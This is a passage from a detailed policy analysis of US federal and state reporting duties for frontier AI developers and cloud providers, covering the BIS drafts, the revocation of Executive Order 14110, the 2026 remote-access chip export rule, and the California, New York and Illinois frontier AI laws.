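Neither Federal Register notice gives any reason to think Commerce meant to compare the reports. The stated purpose was to stop foreign hackers in the January 2024 notice, which covered providers, and to assess the supply, reliability and security of advanced models in the September notice, which covered developers. BIS did not mention provider reports in the September notice as a way to verify what developers told it, although the provider draft was by then more than seven months old.

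### Proposals to include domestic customers

Before either draft appeared, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a way to close the gap. Cloud companies would identify every customer, American or foreign, that used about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. They would verify the customer and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and keep records. They would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Many American developers would therefore not have been reported, but officials could have inspected the records later.

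Heim and colleagues pointed out that Order 14110 named no method of verifying what developers reported, and suggested that providers collect information on domestic frontier developers to help check those reports. A provider could also refuse to supply a very large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. This would have caught a missing report before training began, without requiring the provider to give the government any technical data. They thought Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because IEEPA covers foreign persons and the DPA, in their view, did not provide for continuous reporting and verification.

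Regular reports on all large customers would have allowed a more direct comparison. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's total operations and send the results to BIS twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence. The proposal is meant to enforce limits on restricted customers, but the same calculation would work for an American developer. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the number of seconds in use:

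120,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6,250,000 = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The result depends on the provider's figure for the share of maximum speed. At 30 percent, the same rental gives 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50 percent it gives 3.75 × 10²⁶. BIS could not have treated a small difference from the developer's figure as evidence of a false report, but it would have noticed if the developer had reported nothing.

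*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers and having regulators inspect the providers' usage logs.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer services that prevent the provider from seeing customer data. Egan and Heim expected a strong industry backlash against any rule that seriously weakened that privacy, but argued that providers would not need to see code or data because their rental records would be enough. Heim and colleagues added that only a few large companies would be affected, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. These arguments are good for personal data but weaker for trade secrets, because the size and dates of a training run can reveal a developer's plans.

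To limit what the government would learn, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But a provider could detect a false developer report only if it knew what the developer had told the government. The provider would have needed a copy of the relevant part of the report, or at least proof that the developer had filed one.

Providers can measure the size of a rental more reliably than they can tell what the customer did with it. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten model designs a task used. Most such experiments used tasks the researchers ran themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial cloud. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also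 disguise a training run, although this would usually make the run slower and more expensive.

Experience in banking suggests that the checks could be expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on measures against financial crime, according to Egan and Heim. They argued that their plan would cost far less because it would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Their argument is convincing for training runs as large as the one in the example. Heim and colleagues also worried that new duties could keep smaller providers out of the market, and suggested that the government help develop common standards and free software for the checks.

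After the government required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported. An AI developer could likewise split a training run among cloud providers. In the four-provider example, each provider supplies 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so none would have to report under a threshold of 10²⁶.

Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult to split a training run this way, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, and a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. A run of more than 10²⁷ operations would need that many, but four providers are enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to record how fast a customer was computing, as well as the total, and to share information with one another. Egan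 and Heim warned that antitrust law might restrict such sharing among competitors. If providers had instead reported to BIS above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, BIS could have added up the shares itself.

Provider reports would also have been weaker evidence when the provider had a stake in the developer's success. Heim and colleagues warned that close partners, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, had unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommended more outside scrutiny in these cases, including protected channels for employees to report violations.

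Egan and Heim thought the president would probably have to grant additional authority to cover clusters that developers own themselves, and Heim and colleagues suggested that the regulator might have to inspect those clusters directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a technical alternative, in which the chips would produce digitally signed records of how much computation a training run had used.

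## What the revocation of January 2025 ended and what it left standing

In December 2023 Trump told supporters in Iowa that he would cancel Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, on the grounds that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. Order 14148 gave general reasons about the previous administration's conduct and none specific to AI.

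Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made American dominance in AI the government's goal. The White House added in a fact sheet that Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Neither of Trump's orders discusses the reports required under section 4.2 of Biden's order. If the complaint included those reports, it was mostly about burdens that companies did not yet face.

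Order 14179 also required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

### The survey and the two drafts

The revocation had little effect on the survey, because companies had already sent BIS their answers. It did end Biden's instruction to keep collecting the information "on an ongoing basis". A company that still owed BIS an answer on 20 January arguably had to give one even after the revocation, because the duty came from the Defense Production Act (DPA) and BIS's survey regulation, and Trump had changed neither. Nothing suggests that BIS pursued any company for failing to answer.

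After the revocation, BIS had no instruction to finish the rule on quarterly reports, and Order 14179 gave it a reason to stop. It could still have finished the rule, because the draft relied on the DPA for its legal authority. But BIS would have had to rewrite the draft's explanation, which presented the reports as a way of carrying out Biden's order.

The proposed cloud rule was meant to implement both Order 13984 and Order 14110, according to the draft text that the policy database AGORA reproduces as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). The January 2025 revocation ended only Order 14110. Commerce could have dropped the AI reports and finished the identity checks, which would have been close to the split BSA had asked for, but it has not done so.

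It is less clear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew either draft. An agency can publish a notice of withdrawal or just stop working on a proposal, which has no expiry date. There is no sign of a withdrawal notice for either draft. AGORA still listed the cloud rule as proposed and not enacted when it collected its copy on 18 March 2025, two months after the revocation. Commerce may have abandoned the rule by then without announcing it, but it could also have formally withdrawn it later.

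The difference matters little to companies. It would matter somewhat more to a future administration that wanted to revive one of the drafts, though Commerce would probably still have to invite new comments, because the number of companies above the thresholds and the cost of reporting have both changed since 2024.

A final rule takes more effort to remove. In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide and controlled some model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

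### Lost powers and unused powers

Section 705 of the DPA survived because a president cannot repeal a statute. President Obama's Order 13603 of 2012, which had delegated the Section 705 power to Commerce, also survived, because Order 14148 revoked only actions from Biden's presidency. BIS therefore had the same disputed legal power to survey AI developers on 21 January 2025 as it had a year earlier.

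Congress had set most of the DPA, including the survey power in section 705, to expire on 30 September 2025. If the president wanted a survey after that date, Congress would have to renew the power.

Order 13984 also remained in force, as did the emergency over malicious cyber activity on which it depends. In June 2025 Trump amended Obama's order declaring the emergency but did not end the emergency itself. Commerce therefore kept the authority to require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

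The Commerce Department probably lost the authority to require cloud providers to report foreign training runs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives its powers to the president, who must delegate them before an agency can use them. Biden delegated them to Commerce for the AI reports in subsection 4.2(e) of Executive Order 14110, and that delegation ended when the order was revoked. Commerce might have argued that Executive Order 13984 was broad enough by itself, but that order did not mention AI training.

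| Duty | What the revocation removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of developers and their clusters | The instruction to keep collecting | Section 705, until it expired or Congress renewed it |
| Quarterly developer and cluster reports | The instruction to collect | The same power, and a draft |
| Identity checks on providers' foreign customers | Nothing directly | Order 13984, and a draft |
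| Provider reports on foreign training runs | The instruction and the delegation of power | IEEPA, but probably only after a new presidential order |

The government still had the power to require reports from developers but chose not to use it. It no longer had that power over cloud providers, but Trump could have restored it with a signature, so that loss was also largely a choice.

### A bill that would have put reporting into statute

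A month before the revocation, five senators proposed a bill to give the reports a firmer legal basis. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

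The bill used the order's thresholds. It covered general-purpose models and models designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The owner of a data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would have had to report the owner's name and the data center's location. Unlike the order, the bill would not have required the owner to report the data center's computing power.

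The bill would have required developers to follow federal standards on red-teaming and cybersecurity and report on how they did so, but not to report planned training runs. Its rules on releasing models went much further than the order's. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to test it with a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. A new office in the Commerce Department could then have spent up to 90 days reviewing the results and prohibited the release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could have led to ten years in prison, and other violations could have led to fines of up to $1 million a day.

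This was close to the licensing system that critics had wrongly seen in Order 14110. It also had a drafting problem, because it covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". A model still in training is not accessible to anyone, so a strict reading would have exempted it from the duties meant to apply before release.

The bill would have required cloud providers and chip sellers to check foreign customers' names, internet addresses, owners and places of use, and to identify and report customers or transactions that could pose national security risks. It did not require providers to report a training run as such, and its customer checks did not cover Americans. It could have covered them, because IEEPA's limit to foreign interests does not bind Congress when it writes a new law.

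In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covered developers but not cloud providers. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over information such as training data and weights on request.

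### Testing by agreement

The government continued to learn about advanced models through voluntary agreements with companies. The AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It continued after the revocation and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still part of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the directions of the Commerce Secretary and Trump's AI action plan.

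These agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its release and do related research with the company. Axios called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first, and noted reports from the day before that officials were considering some form of clearance for new models. The June 2026 order that followed made early access to models voluntary. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the White House website, describes the president's AI orders as moving from "clearing barriers" in January 2025 to "frontier security" in 2026.

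For the models it covers, this arrangement gives the government better evidence than a developer report would have, because CAISI's staff can choose what to look for and run the tests themselves. Developer reports covered only the companies' own tests.

The agreements cover much less in other respects. Pre-release testing starts once there is a model to test, whereas the quarterly reports would have started when a developer planned to train one. The announcement does not mention future training runs, large clusters or the security of model weights. It covers five named companies, and a developer that does not want to share its models can decline to sign, whereas BIS's survey was backed by the threat of a subpoena.

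Testing also does not let CAISI check how a developer trained a model. CAISI might find that a model is unusually good at detecting software vulnerabilities, but it could not tell from this how many operations the training took or whose machines the developer used. A provider report would have been the more direct source for both.

### From guidance to licenses

For cloud providers, the government turned from reports to export controls, which require a company to get a license from BIS before sending certain goods to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Export controls suited the government's main worry about cloud computing, which was that Chinese companies were renting American chips they could not legally buy.

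BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Shanghai could therefore use a chip in Kuala Lumpur remotely without a license, even though shipping the same chip to Shanghai might require one.

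BIS began to narrow this gap in May 2025 with guidance issued alongside its announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned data centers and chip exporters that they might need a license if they knew a customer would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also listed warning signs that a customer might be diverting chips. BIS was interpreting its existing rules, and it did not require companies to report regularly.

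In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the buyer checked its own customers and would prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS could learn something from these conditions about who used a particular shipment, but only when an exporter had asked for a license.

Commerce also drafted a much broader rule that would have restricted exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world without American approval. On 13 March a government website recorded that Commerce had withdrawn the draft from review by other agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the discussions as preliminary. Commerce had never published this draft for comment, unlike its two proposals of 2024.

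### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking comments. It took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS wrote in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that Trump had made it the government's preferred term that September.

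The rule requires a license for advanced chips when the company moving them has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center supplying a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. In the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS applies the rule to data centers "wherever located", based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

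A company cannot avoid this test by forming a local subsidiary. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because of its parent.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for European customers and two years later decides to rent them to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if the present owner had nothing to do with the original sale. The rule also applies when a manufacturer has built the American chips into a foreign-made server.

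Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. After that they "face future export restrictions". The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* notes that systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify for the exemption.

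BIS calls the new control a logical extension of its existing ones, since selling the same chips directly to these companies already required a license. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, and BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions support the firm. A data center operator that had relied on those opinions could fairly say that BIS had told it no license was necessary, unless the work fell under the narrower warnings of May 2025.

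### What 12,000,000 units means in chips

The rule counts a volume as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

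12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechPowerUp rounds this to 750, and puts the equivalent for Nvidia's newer B200 at about 330.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes removes the uncertainty about precision in BIS's draft quarterly reporting rule. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the chip scores about 15,800 at either precision.

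The new threshold is less than a hundredth of Order 14110's threshold for a cluster. Together, 760 H100s have a theoretical maximum of about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and at 40 percent of that speed they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model on the chips they rent. They could still use the chips to train smaller models or run finished ones, both of which BIS wanted to control.

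TechPowerUp counts the computing power of every chip in the facility, while Morrison Foerster counts only the computing power available to the listed companies. For a data center with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, the first method gives 316 million TPP and the second 7.9 million, so a license would be required only under the first. BIS's explanation fits the second reading better, because it refers to such a company's access to a significant volume of computing power.

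A customer could try to stay below the limit by splitting its work among providers. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers, for example, would keep each rental to about 11 million TPP. The rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A single training run would need roughly this kind of link between sites, so the rule covers the case in which splitting would help a developer most. Serving a chatbot from ten separate sites requires much less coordination, so a customer might be able to stay below the limit that way.

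### A license compared with a report

A data center now has to investigate who owns its customers before it can know whether it needs a license, and BIS expects it to do "robust due diligence" on ownership. The licensing rules in effect require some of the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024, but the duty to describe a training run has not returned.

| | Provider report in the 2024 draft | License under the 2026 rule |
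|---|---|---|
| Customer | Any foreign person | A company with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in a listed country or Macau |
| Use | Training a large model that could help with hacking | Any use except commercial recommender systems |
| Amount | Left for later; provisionally 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Machines | Those of US providers | Data centers outside the United States |
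| Timing | Within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it | Before the chips move or their use changes |
| What the government can do | Ask for more information | Refuse the license |

If a British company had rented 120,000 H100s from an American provider for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the 2024 draft would have required a report. Because the company is headquartered in Britain, it needs no license, although the rental is about 158 times the new threshold. A Chinese company's rental of 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a finished chatbot would have been far too small to require a report under the order's provisional thresholds. The data center now needs a license, however, because 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold.

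BIS describes the restrictions as applying to exports and transfers to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would seem to fall outside them. The 2024 draft would have covered that rental if the company was training a large enough model.

Where a license is required, it gives the government more control than a provider report would have, because BIS reviews applications case by case and can stop an arrangement before it begins. A report would only have informed the government of a training run that could go ahead anyway. But a license specifies who may use which chips, so unless BIS adds reporting conditions, the government would not learn whether a licensed customer trained one very large model or many small ones. And if data centers turn Chinese customers away, BIS will receive no applications and learn nothing about what those companies do elsewhere.

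BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This restores some reporting, but BIS tied it to chip shipments rather than to what developers train.

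None of these controls apply to an American developer that trains its model on an American provider's machines in the United States. The government may test the finished model if the developer has signed an agreement with CAISI, but no federal rule requires the provider to report the training run.

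## Why the state laws ask developers but not cloud providers

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have covered the customers both federal drafts left out. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, that used enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which puts duties only on developers. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, which also leave out cloud providers.

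### The cluster clause in SB 1047

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster. The act defined a cluster using the speed and network figures from Order 14110, but did not require the machines to be in a single datacenter.

The clause applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The cost condition would probably have excluded few runs at first. At 40 percent of full speed, about 32,000 H100s would need 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. That is about 69 million chip-hours, so the run would have cost over $100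 million at any price above roughly $1.45 per chip-hour.

For such customers, the operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, e-mail address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
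- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator had to assess the customer's plans in every case, whereas Commerce's draft did not make clear whether cloud providers had to look for training runs at all. But the state would have received a provider's report only if the Attorney General asked for it.

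Even so, the bill would have allowed a check that neither federal draft provided. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General. By requesting records from the large cloud companies, the Attorney General could then have identified any customer that was training a covered model but had not sent in a protocol. This check would have worked for an American developer using an American provider's machines, the most common arrangement among the leading companies.

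The check had gaps. A developer training on its own cluster has no cloud customer to identify, so the clause would not have applied. The 32,000 chips in the example are too slow to count as a cluster unless they are part of a larger one. The bill also didn't say over what period to judge whether a customer's computing power was "sufficient". About 8,000 chips can finish the run in a year, so an operator could reasonably have disagreed with the Attorney General about whether the clause covered a customer renting that many.

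The fines for operators were small: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. An operator might have risked $50,000 to keep a customer worth more than $100 million, though the Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction.

### The objections and the veto

In June 2024, an earlier version of the bill would have required cluster operators to publish uniform price schedules and barred them from unlawfully discriminating among customers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The legislature removed both requirements before passing the bill, but it widened the shutdown duty, which in June had covered only resources used to train a covered model.

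The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, had objected to the clause in March. It worried that operators would keep personal information for seven years, and that state officials could too easily demand that information or the shutdown of a model. It thought this could lead to "troublesome government control" over models with legitimate uses. The final bill partly addressed the privacy concern by letting operators ask a company for corporate contact details instead of a named individual's. It did not specify when an operator had to use the shutdown capability or who could order a shutdown.

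In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups asked Newsom for a veto. They called the customer checks "extremely intrusive and industry-killing" and predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers. They wrote that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the bill, which had passed eight days earlier, referred to training one. Training is easier to recognize from the size of a rental, and few customers rent on that scale. Those few would have had trouble finding a foreign provider with enough chips. The groups' concern about privacy was better founded, because the records could have revealed when a company was training its next model.

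The clause had a legal weakness not mentioned in either letter. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud companies may tell state and federal authorities about their customers, and a state cannot create an exception to a federal law. The Attorney General would probably have needed a subpoena for at least some of the records, which would have slowed the check but not prevented it.

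None of these objections appears in the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned the companies "providing the computing power" once, when he summarized the bill, and did not criticize their duties. He objected that the bill chose its targets by size and cost and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. According to Fortune (2024), he proposed that a group of researchers led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, develop new guardrails for future legislation.

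### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), still defines frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. BIS's draft quarterly reporting rule had left unclear whether these stages counted together.

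A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A company that slightly modifies another developer's frontier model therefore does not seem to become a frontier developer. The definition covers a company from the first day of a training run, but the law does not require the company to tell anyone that the run has begun.

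The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

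- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

In the framework, the company must explain how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

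Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller companies, the report is short and covers facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details from anything they publish, but must describe what they removed and why.

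Developers do not have to produce a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Instead, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The duty applies only if the company has made an assessment, though a company that made none might be breaking its own framework.

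Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts by itself as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company might have nothing to report if a foreign government had copied its weights but not yet used them to hurt anyone. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

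The law also protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

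Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not need a framework. It would have to report incidents and publish the short transparency report, but the penalty section sets no fine if it does neither. BIS's draft quarterly rule had no revenue condition and would have required the start-up to report its training run.

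California has not yet had to publish anything about what it has received under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Both annual reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. The law does not require any public account of the internal-use summaries, so the annual reports may reveal little about models that companies have trained but not released.

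### Why the cluster clause did not return

Neither Newsom's veto message nor the legislature's findings in SB 53 explains why SB 53 leaves out cloud providers. The change was not due to new sponsors. A California Senate analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

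California seems to have dropped the cluster clause as part of a general shift from controls to disclosure, and not because legislators had found a particular fault with it. SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53, it noted amendments made to address opponents' concerns, so the bill's authors were still trying to reduce opposition at that stage. Bringing back a clause that 14 business groups had attacked would have made that harder.

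SB 53's findings support this reading. In them, the legislature credits Newsom's expert group with "sound principles" and names whistleblower protection and public information sharing as the main ways to provide transparency. It also says the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. SB 53 largely turned that practice into a legal duty. Cloud companies had no comparable practice of publishing information about their largest customers, and they usually promise to keep that information private.

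The limits of state jurisdiction may also help explain why the laws ask developers but not cloud providers, although nobody involved seems to have given this as a reason. A developer that offers its model to the public has users in California wherever it trained the model. But a cloud company in Texas that rents a cluster to a developer in Seattle may have no connection to California until the finished model is released, and by then a report on the training run would be much less useful.

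Newsom's main argument for the veto does not explain why SB 53 left out cloud providers. He had objected to regulating models by size, but SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models might become dangerous, and left that problem to future laws.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's required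 frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

The state laws differ mainly in what the state receives and how soon. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It does not protect whistleblowers or require audits, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists auditing among the act's requirements.

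To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The list could show that a cloud company has a stake in the developer, the situation in which Heim and colleagues most feared collusion, but it would not show whose machines the developer trains on.

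The new office can consider further reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers how much computation they used and which cloud company supplied it. Extending the duty to cloud companies would be much harder to justify, because the act regulates only developers.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring) describes California's law as its model. Registration and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois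 has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois differs from the other states in requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the framework requirements. Under the version that the Illinois Senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. That version also requires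 the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials could be limited to a redacted copy too.

New York may follow. A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would require annual verification by an outside party and let state officials inspect the unredacted report. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers. The verifier would have to report any conflict between its findings and what the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk.

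None of the three laws imposes duties on companies for renting out computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can be covered only as developers of their own models. A company that rents large clusters to frontier developers but trains no frontier models itself has no duties under these laws.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

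The order does not cancel any state law. To override California's or New York's law, the administration would need a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. JD Supra advised companies to assume that both states' requirements would stay fully in force in the near term, but warned that the risk of litigation had grown. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), last checked against New York's code on 24 October 2026, still listed 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date.

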